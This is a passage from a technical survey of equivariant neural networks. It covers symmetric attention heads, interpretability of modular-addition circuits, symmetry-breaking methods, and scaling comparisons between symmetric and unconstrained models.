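$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first head, a token with a left-facing snout attends strongly to tokens with right-facing snouts. The second head does the reverse. Neither head is symmetric, but mirroring the image swaps their roles.

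Both arrangements have eight free numbers. The first has two in each of four matrices, and the second has four in each of one head's two matrices, which then determine the other head. The two arrangements share only the functions that need just one attention pattern, because a symmetric head is its own mirror image and a second head that mirrors it would have the same pattern. A layer that stays exactly symmetric while training moves it from one arrangement to the other must therefore pass through a function with a single pattern, whereas an unconstrained layer can avoid doing so.

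### One head for each orientation

*Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2025) extends the mirrored arrangement to larger groups, such as the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron. The network represents the input in 12 reference frames, with one head for each. One head's matrices are free, and the other 11 heads are rotated copies of it. With 24 heads, two would be free. An unconstrained layer of the same size has 12 times as many parameters but needs the same amount of computation.

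The alternative is for every frame to use the same attention pattern. Islam and colleagues call this invariant attention and point out that it can't vary with orientation, although the copied features still rotate correctly. According to Ông and Bökman, researchers have so far implemented only the two extremes of what the theorem allows, in which either every head is individually symmetric or all the heads move with the group.

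On the small images of CIFAR-10, the ordinary transformer reached 91.65% accuracy with 85.1 million parameters, while a version with the six symmetries of a triangle reached 92.78% with 14.2 million. On ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned objects, the tetrahedral version scored 86.11%, against 83.68% for the ordinary transformer. The symmetry helped even though neither task strictly has it, since both datasets have a preferred upward direction. These comparisons hold computation fixed but not parameter count, so part of the gain may come from having fewer parameters.

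As with copied neurons, an analyst would have one head to study instead of 12, but that head would be no easier to read.

### Why one design cannot cover every symmetric layer

The designer must choose how the symmetry permutes the attention heads and also how to divide each head's width among the irreducible representations. That width is limited, because heads are usually much narrower than the token vectors.

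Four numbers at the corners of a square, rotated by quarter turns, split into their average, the alternating sum $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, which changes sign under a quarter turn, and the pair $(x_1 - x_3,\, x_2 - x_4)$, which rotates like a point in the plane. A QK matrix that commutes with quarter turns multiplies the average by $a$ and the alternating sum by $b$, and it rotates and scales the pair. The part that acts on the pair is either zero or uses two dimensions, because a quarter turn maps no line through the origin of the plane to itself. A head of width 2 can therefore use the average and the alternating sum, or only the pair.

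Symmetry requires each entry of the pair's block to give zero when multiplied by $a$ or $b$. A symmetric design computes all these numbers from its free parameters, and with weight sharing the formulas are polynomials. The product of two nonzero polynomials is nonzero for at least some parameter values. So if the design guarantees symmetry for all parameter values, either its formulas for $a$ and $b$ are always zero or its formula for the pair's block is always zero. Training can't switch between the two, because the choice is part of the architecture. An unconstrained head can reach both families by passing through asymmetric settings.

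Ông and Bökman prove a general version of this argument. To cover every equivariant function that an unconstrained attention layer can compute, one needs at least

$$\frac{1}{H!}\; c_{G,d}(\rho)^{2H}$$

symmetric designs of the same size. Here $G$ is a finite group, $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ is the width of each head and $\rho$ is the group's action on the token vectors. The number $c_{G,d}(\rho)$ counts the different ways to fill a head of width $d$ with irreducible representations until no more fit. The exponent is $2H$ because each head makes the choice once for its QK matrix and once for its OV matrix. Reordering the heads changes nothing, hence the division by $H!$. In the example of the square, $c = 2$, so a single head of width 2 needs at least four designs and two such heads need at least eight.

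The bound counts only families in which every head is individually symmetric. Adding those in which heads change places could only increase it.

Ông and Bökman consider a layer of realistic size, with eight heads of width 96 and the eight symmetries of a square acting on tokens of length 768. Under these symmetries, features come in four one-dimensional types and one two-dimensional type. There are 2,000,425 ways to divide 96 dimensions among these types. Raising this number to the 16th power and dividing by $8!$ gives about $1.6 \times 10^{96}$ designs.

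A single head is the exception. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) had already shown that its equivariant layer with one head can compute every equivariant function that ordinary one-head attention can. This agrees with the bound when the head is as wide as the token vector, because everything then fits in the head and $c = 1$.

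The huge number is a count of exact designs, and two designs count as different even if one gives 20 dimensions to a certain type and the other gives it 21. Ông and Bökman prove nothing about how well one design can approximate a function from another, and the vision transformers of Nordström and colleagues matched ordinary ones with just one of these designs in their symmetric layers. The theorem shows that a symmetric layer of the same size loses some symmetric functions as well as asymmetric ones, but it does not establish how much this loss reduces accuracy.

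### Six designs and an unconstrained student

To see the difference in practice, Ông and Bökman built six two-head layers that respect the eight symmetries of a square. Each head was symmetric on its own in three of the layers, while reflections swapped the two heads in the other three. Within each set of three, the layers differed in the representations their heads used. The tokens had eight coordinates, and each head had width 4.

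The researchers gave each of the six designs random weights and used it as a teacher. They trained all six designs and an unconstrained layer to imitate each teacher's outputs on random tokens, and kept the best of five training runs for each pairing. The unconstrained student learned from all six teachers. Symmetric students learned from teachers of their own design but, with two exceptions, learned almost nothing from the others. In both exceptions, the student's heads contained every type of representation that the teacher used.

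The experiment shows that training can find these families from an unconstrained start, at least in a very small layer. It probably exaggerates the effect of choosing the wrong design. At width 4, two designs often differ in half of the dimensions a head can use, whereas at width 96 they could differ in only one or two. Random teachers also use everything their design allows, which a real task may not do.

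### Avoiding the choice with more heads

Group averaging, which averages a function over all transformed copies of its input, removes the need to choose. For an attention layer, it replaces each head by $|G|$ heads with the matrices

$$\rho(g)\,M_h\,\rho(g)^{-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{|G|}\,\rho(g)\,R_h\,\rho(g)^{-1},$$

one for each group element $g$. The original matrices are free, so the averaged layer has exactly as many free parameters as the unconstrained one. Since averaging leaves an equivariant function unchanged, the averaged layer can compute every symmetric function that the original could.

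In the mirror example, averaging gives four heads, the two originals and their mirror images. Each original coincides with its own image if both are individually symmetric, or with the other's image if the two are mirror images of each other. The same four-head layer can represent both arrangements.

With eight heads and eight symmetries, the averaged layer has 64 heads and needs about eight times as many operations as the original. This is an upper limit on the size needed, and Ông and Bökman leave the smallest sufficient size as an open problem. For symmetric ReLU networks with one hidden layer, doubling the neurons is enough for a group of any size, but no comparable result exists for attention.

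### The arrangement a vision transformer found

If a designer has to commit to one arrangement, it would help to know which ones training tends to produce. Ông and Bökman trained a vision transformer on images of a smoothly varying field, drawn as one small arrow per patch. The network had to output the field at each patch and how it changes from place to place. Its first 11 layers respected the eight symmetries of a square by construction. The last attention layer, with six heads, was unconstrained, and the training loss had no term encouraging equivariance.

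After training, the researchers applied each of the eight moves to every head's matrices and checked which head the result most resembled. Four heads changed places among themselves, and the other two were each symmetric. The inferred permutations also combined as a group action requires, which accidental matches would be unlikely to do. The matches were approximate, and they measured distances in a way that ignores directions the earlier layers never use.

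Earlier layers whose features transformed in a known way helped training, as did randomly rotating and reflecting the training images. The result is still good evidence that an unconstrained attention layer can organise its heads as the theorem predicts without a direct incentive to do so. It goes further than the result from Shahverdi and colleagues' autoencoder, where mirroring the image swapped two of eight heads.

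Neither of the two existing kinds of design could have produced this arrangement. In one, each head is symmetric on its own, so heads cannot change places. The other, like that of Islam and colleagues, uses sets of eight heads for this group, but the layer had only six heads. In the trained layer, the group's eight moves permuted four of the heads, so each of the four was symmetric under one reflection as well as being a rotated copy of the others. Ông and Bökman did not test whether forcing the last layer into an existing design would have reduced accuracy.

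### Addition as rotation

Their other experiment uses modular addition, a task that interpretability researchers often study. Addition modulo $p$ works like a clock with $p$ hours, so nine plus five is two modulo 12. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and worked out its algorithm, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as rotating points on a circle.

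The network represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the frequency. It then combines two numbers with the angle addition formulas,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb,$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. On the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, nine is 270° and five is 150°. Together they make 420°, the same angle as 60°, which is two o'clock.

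With only one frequency and a large $p$, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. When $p = 100$, it scores 1 and they score $\cos 3.6° \approx 0.998$. Networks therefore use several frequencies, and a wrong answer rarely scores well on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the combined weight of the wrong answers falls exponentially as the number of frequencies grows, assuming that each neuron uses only one frequency.

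*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that report the circles and calls the pattern a robust regularity. But finding circles did not settle which algorithm the networks run. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues named Nanda's algorithm the "Clock" and reported a different one, the "Pizza", that solves the same task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that researchers in 2025 brought the known addition algorithms under one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem recovers a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 is 14. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the possible sums until one is left.

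### Polygons of heads

Ông and Bökman trained a single attention layer, with 32 heads of width 8 and no MLP, to take three numbers $(a, b, c)$ and output the sums $(b+c,\, c+a,\, a+b)$ modulo $p$, for $p$ equal to 24, 15 or 17. The input represents each number as a list of $p$ entries with a single 1 at that number's position. Adding $g$ to every input moves the 1s by $g$ places and adds $2g$ to every answer, so the task has a symmetry group with $p$ members.

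A QK matrix in this network is a $p \times p$ table of scores, one for each pair of numbers. The theorem implies that shifting a head's table diagonally must produce the table of some head in the layer. If one head makes 3 attend to 7, shifting its table by one place gives a head that makes 4 attend to 8. A shift acts as a rotation on the plane for a single frequency, so the projections of heads that the shift swaps must form the corners of a regular polygon in that plane.

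The trained layers had this structure. With $p = 24$, QK matrices formed a "crown", a regular polygon with 12 corners that lie alternately above and below a plane. With $p = 15$, 26 heads formed a polygon with 15 corners. Some corners consisted of two or three heads with nearly the same QK matrix, and the polygon in the OV matrices appeared only after the researchers summed the OV matrices of the heads at each corner. The clusters that the theorem covers therefore do occur in training.

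Six heads remained in the $p = 15$ layer. Two were individually symmetric, and the other four formed a square, which cannot occur in an exactly equivariant layer because the number of clusters that change places must divide 15. The square contributed only about 0.5% of the total squared size of the matrices. With $p = 17$, eight heads formed an octagon, which exact equivariance also rules out. Ông and Bökman suggest that an octagon is close enough to a circle for training to get stuck there.

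All of this came from a second training error, which penalised departures from equivariance on random vectors that never occur in the task. When the researchers trained on addition alone, the layer learned the task without becoming equivariant. The theorem defines equivariance over all vectors, but a network can give correct answers for all $p$ possible inputs per token and still behave irregularly on other vectors.

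### Perfect structure and no correct answers

The layers for $p = 24$, $15$ and $17$ all showed the predicted polygons. On sums not used in training, the layer for 24 was right every time and the layer for 17 was right 95% of the time. The layer for 15 got all of these sums wrong, although it got every training example right.

A few lines of algebra explain how this is possible. Suppose a function $f(a, b)$ respects the symmetry of addition, so that

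$$f(a+g,\, b+g) = f(a,b) + 2g \quad\text{for every } g.$$

Then it must have the form

$$f(a,b) = a + b + e(b-a),$$

where the error $e$ can be any function of the difference between the two numbers. The symmetry says nothing about $e$. For example, the rule "double the first number" satisfies the condition perfectly, because adding $g$ to both inputs adds $2g$ to $2a$. It is wrong whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. A perfectly symmetric network can thus have 0% accuracy on such pairs.

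The symmetry extends a correct answer on one example to its shifted copies, but this may not have helped at all on the test set. The numbers of training triples are exact multiples of $p$ (1,395 is $93 \times 15$), as they would be if the researchers had set aside whole families of shifted triples for testing. A network would then need to learn addition itself, not just its symmetry, to get any test answer right.

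Random guessing among 15 answers would have got about 72 of the 1,080 right, so the layer had probably learned a rule that was systematically wrong for new triples. The cause is unclear. The $p = 15$ layer had the fewest training examples, and networks on this task sometimes generalise only long after memorising the training set, so more data or training beyond 40,000 steps might have helped. An analyst who saw only the polygons could not have distinguished this layer from the one that adds correctly.

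Ông and Bökman conclude that the structure comes entirely from equivariance and not from the task, as their theorem would predict. The polygons are therefore reliable evidence that the layer respects the symmetry on arbitrary inputs, but almost no evidence that it computes sums. Every equivariant layer whose heads the symmetry permutes has the same kind of polygons, whatever it computes. The recurring weight pattern of the in-context classifier was weak evidence for the same reason.

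### Regular patterns in language models

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in how language models represent numbers. Earlier researchers had noticed that the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 contain strong periodic components, especially with periods 2, 5 and 10, which could mean that a model has learned to use last digits. Fu and colleagues found the same components in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

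Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's remainder from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85 for the remainder modulo 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, scored at chance after training on the same text, although its periodic component was stronger. Periodicity separates the average vectors of the ten remainders, but the groups still overlap if the vectors within each group vary much more than the averages do. Fu and colleagues prove that a periodic component is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the remainder, and they call the usual inference from such peaks unreliable.

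A stricter test is to look for the intermediate steps of the calculation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a network that receives pictures of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and generates a picture of their sum. It argues that an algorithmic solution must multiply a factor from $a$ by a factor from $b$, as in $\cos wa \cos wb$, and looks for these products. The attention layers expose the separate factors, and the products appear in the MLP before its nonlinear function. The rule "double the first number" would fail this test because it doesn't use $b$. Ông and Bökman report no comparable test for the $p = 15$ layer.

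### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is the simplest case of a family of tasks in which a network receives two members of a group and has to name their product. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, prove that gradient descent on this task finds the group's irreducible representations in some networks without a symmetry constraint, even for groups where the order of multiplication matters. For addition modulo $p$, these representations are the frequencies.

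In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn to multiply $k$ group elements. They prove that a two-layer network with very small starting weights learns one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the input encodes the elements. To learn the task perfectly, the network needs a width that grows exponentially with $k$. Deeper networks can avoid this by multiplying adjacent pairs in parallel, which takes about $\log k$ layers.

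Structure can also be present but hidden by the usual coordinates. Researchers who trained transformers on multiplication modulo a prime had reported that the networks used all frequencies, rather than the few seen for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* extends the rotation account to this case using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets $3^5 = 5$, which is 12 modulo 7. Listing the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition, and a pattern that uses few frequencies in this order can spread over all of them in the usual order. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the approach to some composite moduli, where multiplication no longer forms a group because some numbers, such as 2 modulo 6, have no inverse.

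For groups with a richer structure, several teams describe networks that break the problem into smaller ones. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, a 2026 conference paper, studies the rotations and reflections of regular polygons and reports that MLPs and transformers learn the same method. Sets of neurons each compute part of the answer, and the output layer combines the parts. The number of sets needed grows only logarithmically. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) finds a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem in networks trained on another family of groups.

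Researchers have disagreed about how networks multiply group elements. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) described networks that use irreducible representations, while Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found circuits based on cosets in networks trained on permutations of five and six items. For example, all the permutations that send item 1 to place 3 form a coset. A network can compute where the product of two permutations sends item 1 using only where the first sends it and where the second sends whatever is in that place.

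Stander and colleagues present their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues as a warning about interpretability research. More evidence of representations in the weights would not resolve the disagreement, because a neuron that responds to a coset also has a regular pattern when decomposed into irreducible representations. The two accounts predict different intermediate quantities, so it would be more informative to change those quantities inside the network and observe its answer.

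## Tasks whose answer is less symmetric than the input

In small ReLU networks and attention layers, extra neurons or heads can recover the functions that a symmetry constraint removes, but they do not help when the correct answer has less symmetry than the input. An equivariant network then fails predictably, and Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2021), in *Finding symmetry breaking order parameters with Euclidean neural networks*, use this failure to identify what information the data lack.

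### The limit and its proof

A self-symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. A quarter turn about the centre is a self-symmetry of a square but not of a longer rectangle. Suppose $f$ is equivariant and $g$ is a self-symmetry of the input $x$, so that $g \cdot x = x$. Then

$$g \cdot f(x) = f(g \cdot x) = f(x).$$

The first step uses equivariance and the second uses $g \cdot x = x$. Every self-symmetry of the input is therefore also a self-symmetry of the output. Physicists call this Curie's principle, after Pierre Curie, who stated a version of it in 1894.

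The proof doesn't depend on a network's layers, width or training, so it also covers networks that are symmetric as a whole but not layer by layer. For example, swapping the first two numbers in the list $(5, 5, 2)$ leaves it unchanged, so every permutation-equivariant network gives those two positions equal outputs and can't mark just one of them as the largest. Classifiers with invariant labels don't have this problem, because an invariant output has every symmetry in the group.

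### A square that has to become a rectangle

Smidt and colleagues trained two networks, both equivariant to rotations and reflections in space, to move four points. One had to turn a rectangle into a square and the other a square into a rectangle. Each had a single training example and 2 to 4 million parameters. The first network learned its task perfectly within 100 training steps. The second never fitted its example, however long it trained.

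Coordinates show why. Let the square have corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ and the target rectangle $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$. Reflection in the diagonal $y = x$ swaps the two coordinates. It maps the square to itself and keeps the corner $(1, 1)$ in place, so the new position of that corner must also lie on the diagonal, at some point $(c, c)$. Its squared distance from the target $(2, 1)$ is

$$(c-2)^2 + (c-1)^2,$$

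which is smallest at $c = 1.5$, where it equals 0.5. The same argument applies to the other corners, so the best available output is a larger square, $(\pm 1.5, \pm 1.5)$. This is the average of the wide rectangle and the tall one, $(\pm 1, \pm 2)$, although the training data contain only the wide one.

Now suppose wide and tall targets are equally common. A network that always outputs the wide rectangle has a squared error per corner of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, averaging 1. A network that always outputs the larger square has an error of 0.5 every time. Squared error therefore favours the square, even though it is never the correct answer. Group averaging would turn the first network into the second, and its guarantee of no higher expected error still holds.

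Smidt and colleagues trained networks to output a signal on a sphere for each corner, instead of coordinates. The signal's peaks mark the corner's possible new positions. After training on the square, the signal had two equal peaks, one for each rectangle. An analyst can therefore see both candidate answers, which the averaged coordinates would hide.

### Finding the missing quantity from the gradient

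An unconstrained network could easily learn this example by storing a preference for the horizontal direction in its weights. Its training error would then not reveal that the square alone doesn't determine the answer, whereas the symmetric network's remaining error does. The constraint is useful here because it doesn't preserve behaviour, and the structure it exposes is in the data rather than the weights.

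To find the missing information, Smidt and colleagues gave the points an extra input, initially zero and the same for all four. They trained the weights until the error stopped falling, then alternated between adjusting the weights and the extra input, each by following the gradient of the error.

A small example, not taken from their paper, shows what this gradient contains. Let the added input be a number $s$ that changes sign under a quarter turn but not under a half turn or a left-right reflection, as $x^2 - y^2$ does. A simple equivariant rule moves the corner $(1,1)$ to $(1.5 + ks,\ 1.5 - ks)$, where $k$ is a weight. For the wide rectangle, the squared error is

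$$(ks - 0.5)^2 + (0.5 - ks)^2 = 2\,(ks - 0.5)^2.$$

At $s = 0$, the error's slope with respect to $s$ is $-2k$. Unless $k$ is zero, giving $s$ a small value with the same sign as $k$ therefore lowers the error, which reaches zero at $ks = 0.5$.

If the added input were an arrow in the plane, the gradient at an added input of zero would be zero. The error doesn't change when the input, the added input and the target all rotate together, and a half turn leaves both the square and the rectangle unchanged. A half turn must therefore leave this gradient unchanged too. But a half turn reverses every arrow, so the gradient must be zero. In general, the gradient has every self-symmetry that the input and target share, but may lack those that only the input has. It shows what kind of quantity is missing, but not its size or sign, because doubling $s$ and halving $k$ gives the same output.

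Smidt and colleagues offered the network many kinds of added input, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. Four components remained. All four distinguish the $x$ direction from the $y$ direction while keeping the full symmetry of the rectangle, and the simplest corresponds to $x^2 - y^2$. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter, and the usual way to find it is to look up the group's irreducible representations in a table. The table gives the same answer. The other three components behave just like $x^2 - y^2$ under the symmetries of the square, so the gradient can't separate them without a further penalty on complicated inputs. (One of the four is of a higher degree than any added input the paper lists, so its description of the setup probably contains a slip.)

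### Tilted octahedra in a crystal

Perovskites are crystals with the formula ABX₃. Each B atom sits at the centre of an octahedron of X atoms, and neighbouring octahedra share corners. In the most symmetric form, the octahedra line up on a cubic grid, but in many perovskites they tilt in alternating patterns. Smidt and colleagues trained a network to produce a tilted structure from the cubic one and gave each B atom its own extra input.

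Training produced a pseudovector of the same length at every B atom. A pseudovector, such as an axis of rotation, rotates like an ordinary vector but behaves differently under reflection. Each octahedron therefore rotates by the same angle about its own axis. The pattern of axes matched a group-theoretical analysis that Howard and Stokes published in 1998. When the researchers set one component of the added inputs to zero and forced non-adjacent B atoms to share an input, the network produced a structure whose symmetry was intermediate between those of the cubic and tilted structures.

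The recovered numbers are easy to interpret because they describe rotations one can draw. But the researchers already knew the answer, so the experiment validates the method without discovering anything new. They suggest using the method to look for unknown influences, such as an uneven magnetic field in an accelerator, but did not try this.

The method also assumes that the missing quantity is one fixed value shared by all examples. If half the squares become wide and half become tall, the slopes $-2k$ and $2k$ cancel, so the best shared value of $s$ is zero. Each example then needs its own value of $s$, and there must be some way to obtain that value for new inputs.

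### Choosing one of the equivalent answers

One solution is to accept any of the equivalent answers. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, define relaxed equivariance by the condition

$$f(g \cdot x) = g h \cdot f(x) \quad \text{for some self-symmetry } h \text{ of } x.$$

For an input without self-symmetries, this is ordinary equivariance. Given a square, the network may output the wide rectangle. If the square turns by 10°, the output must be that rectangle turned by 10° or 100°.

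Kaba and Ravanbakhsh give three reasons why symmetric inputs matter, even though a randomly drawn list of real numbers almost never has a self-symmetry under a finite group: graphs are discrete and often symmetric, physical data are biased towards symmetric states, and ReLU can create symmetry inside a network. For example, ReLU turns $(-1, -2, 3)$ into $(0, 0, 3)$, after which an equivariant layer can't distinguish the first two entries.

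Nearly symmetric inputs are difficult too. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that if a network magnifies differences between inputs by at most a factor $K$, then

$$\|g \cdot f(x) - f(x)\| \le K\, \|g \cdot x - x\|.$$

If the input is a rectangle only 1% longer than it is wide, with corners $(\pm 1.01, \pm 1)$, swapping the coordinates moves each corner by $0.01\sqrt2$. The same swap moves each corner of the wide target by $\sqrt2$, so the network would need $K \ge 100$, which would make it very sensitive to small errors in the input.

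This bound also counts against a common remedy, adding random noise to the input. A little noise removes the exact symmetry, but a smooth network needs a lot of noise to produce a clearly asymmetric output. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh instead derive a condition for linear layers that satisfy relaxed equivariance. They report no experiments and warn that the condition could take a lot of computation to solve for large groups.

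### Symmetric probabilities, asymmetric samples

*Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the symmetry to the probabilities of the answers. If the wide and tall rectangles each have probability ½, a quarter turn swaps the two rectangles but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Curie's principle still holds for the distribution of answers.

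Their method, SymPE, finds a transformation that relates the input to a standard pose. An input without self-symmetries has only one such transformation, but a square has eight, so the method picks one at random. It then applies the transformation to a learned vector and gives the result to an ordinary equivariant network as an extra input. In the example above, this means setting $s$ to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Lawrence and colleagues prove that an equivariant function with such an input, plus ordinary random noise, can represent every equivariant distribution.

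One experiment tested SymPE, a symmetry-breaking method, on networks that compress a graph into one code per node and then reconstruct its links. In a ring of four nodes, all nodes are interchangeable, so an equivariant network gives them the same code and the decoder can't distinguish neighbours from opposite nodes. On random graphs, at least 44% of which had self-symmetries, the reconstruction error was 3.9% without symmetry breaking, 2.3% with random noise and 0.77% with SymPE. The network without symmetry breaking had about 101,000 parameters and the one with SymPE about 102,000, so size doesn't explain the difference between them.

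In another test, the network had to predict the lowest-energy arrangement of small magnets on a grid. When the forces between neighbours are the same everywhere, shifting the grid leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant network must give every magnet the same direction. The plain network could therefore predict the phase in which all magnets align, but it needed SymPE to predict the checkerboard and striped phases.

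The results for generating molecules are harder to interpret. Adding SymPE to an existing generator lowered the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable real molecules are under the model, from 129.7 to 30.3. But the share of chemically valid molecules rose only from 95.4% to 96.1%, a gain smaller than the baseline's reported spread of 1.1 points. Lawrence and colleagues note that the baseline was already close to the data on such measures.

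The SymPE paper leaves partial symmetry breaking, where the output keeps some of the input's symmetries, to future work. Turning a square into a rectangle is an example, because the rectangle keeps four of the square's eight symmetries. SymPE chooses among eight transformations when there are only two possible rectangles, so the network has to learn that four choices lead to each one. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) reduces this redundancy by using the symmetries of both the input and the output.

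### Later designs

*Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) also learns a symmetric distribution, using a generative method that gradually turns random noise into samples. One example is a compressed beam, which can buckle to either side.

Randomness is unnecessary when the asymmetry is known and always the same. In *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*, Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026) add a fixed input with exactly the symmetries the designer wants to keep. For instance, an arrow pointing up reduces all rotations and reflections of space to those that keep the arrow pointing up. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) use a similar input only during training.

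*Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) instead lets the weights break the symmetry. Weights that an equivariant layer would tie together start out equal but can diverge during training. The paper argues that the trained network keeps the self-symmetries that the input and target share. For the square and the rectangle, the weights for quarter turns should diverge from those for half turns, so an analyst could see from the weights which symmetry was broken.

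### Telling this failure from lack of capacity

Training error can also stop falling because a network has too little capacity, but adding neurons reduces that error, as with the function that needed six neurons in a symmetric ReLU layer. In the square task, the error is 0.5 per corner at every width. One can often predict such an error before training by comparing an input with its target, because no equivariant network of any size can fit the pair if the input has a self-symmetry that the target lacks.

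The kinds of feature in a network matter as well as their number. In *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) study outputs that are more symmetric than Curie's principle requires, and prove that the structure of the feature space sets a lower limit on this extra symmetry. Suppose a layer describes a rectangle using only arrows in the plane. The rectangle's half-turn symmetry again forces every arrow to be zero, so the layer loses the rectangle's orientation. Adding more arrows would not help, but a single feature that transforms like $x^2 - y^2$ could keep the orientation. A test that widens the network should therefore also add new kinds of feature.

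Too little capacity can also cause the opposite problem, a model breaking a symmetry that the task has. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) gives the example of comparing two directions in space by their inner product, $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3$. An attention head of width 2 can add up only two such products. A rotation-invariant head of that width can only output a constant, so the best option is to ignore one axis, which makes the score depend on orientation. Increasing the width to 3 removes the problem.

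Chlon and Chlon trained heads of widths 1 to 20 to reproduce a more complicated rotation-invariant score. With squared error, the heads were almost perfectly symmetric at widths 1, 4, 9 and 16, where complete irreducible representations fill the head, and clearly asymmetric at all other widths. They therefore suggest varying the width to see whether the asymmetry nearly disappears at the predicted values.

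The test is less clear-cut for heads trained through a softmax. When attention concentrated on relatively few tokens, asymmetric heads did better than every symmetric head in the comparison at 16 of the 20 widths, including one where the theory for evenly spread attention predicts a symmetric optimum. At width 10, a symmetric head had a lower error, but training from random weights did not find it. An asymmetric head can therefore result from training as well as from too little width, and one has to fit the best symmetric head of the same width to identify the cause.

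## Rigid bodies and molecules: symmetric and unconstrained models as scale grows

A common argument against building symmetry into a network is that a large enough network will learn it from examples. The constraint would then help when data are scarce but hurt when they are plentiful, because it also limits what a network of a given size can express. The vision transformers with built-in symmetry performed about as well as ordinary ones, but photographs are only roughly symmetric. Physics offers a cleaner test because its symmetries are exact. For example, rotating a molecule in empty space rotates the forces on its atoms and leaves its energy unchanged.

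Two research groups have measured how the errors of symmetric and unconstrained models fall as compute grows. Both found that the symmetric models had lower errors, but they disagree about whether the gap widens with more compute. Yet some of the most accurate models of molecules have no built-in rotation symmetry.

### Falling and colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how rigid objects fall and collide. Each simulated scene contains three to ten objects, whose surfaces are made of small flat faces, about 5,500 per scene on average. The network receives the positions of all the corners at two moments and must predict them at a third. Collisions make this difficult because they rarely happen at a corner and the forces change almost instantly. The task is symmetric under all rotations, reflections and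 translations, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr), which is equivariant to these transformations. They chose GATr because it otherwise follows the standard transformer design closely. Some of its features are lists of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions or rotations, and that change in a known way when the scene moves. Both models treat each face as a token and ignore the order of the tokens, so the ordinary transformer has some symmetry too.

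They trained models with budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, trying several combinations of model size and training length at each budget. They then fitted the loss with the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens seen in training. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as that quantity grows. Choosing the best $N$ and $D$ for a budget of $C$ operations gives the lowest achievable loss:

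$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant model did better at every compute budget. According to the fitted scaling laws, the ordinary transformer's loss was 2.3 times as high at $10^{16}$ operations and 1.8 times as high at $10^{19}$. If the exponents were exact, the ordinary transformer would catch up at about $10^{27}$ operations. But their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the data fit a constant advantage just as well. Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as roughly a factor of 2 throughout.

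This advantage depends on how one counts compute. By the fitted law, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. But Brehmer and colleagues found that training time could differ by up to ten times between two models with the same nominal operation count, and that GATr's many small operations used the hardware inefficiently. Much of the advantage could therefore disappear in practice unless someone writes faster code for the equivariant model.

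### Force fields for molecules

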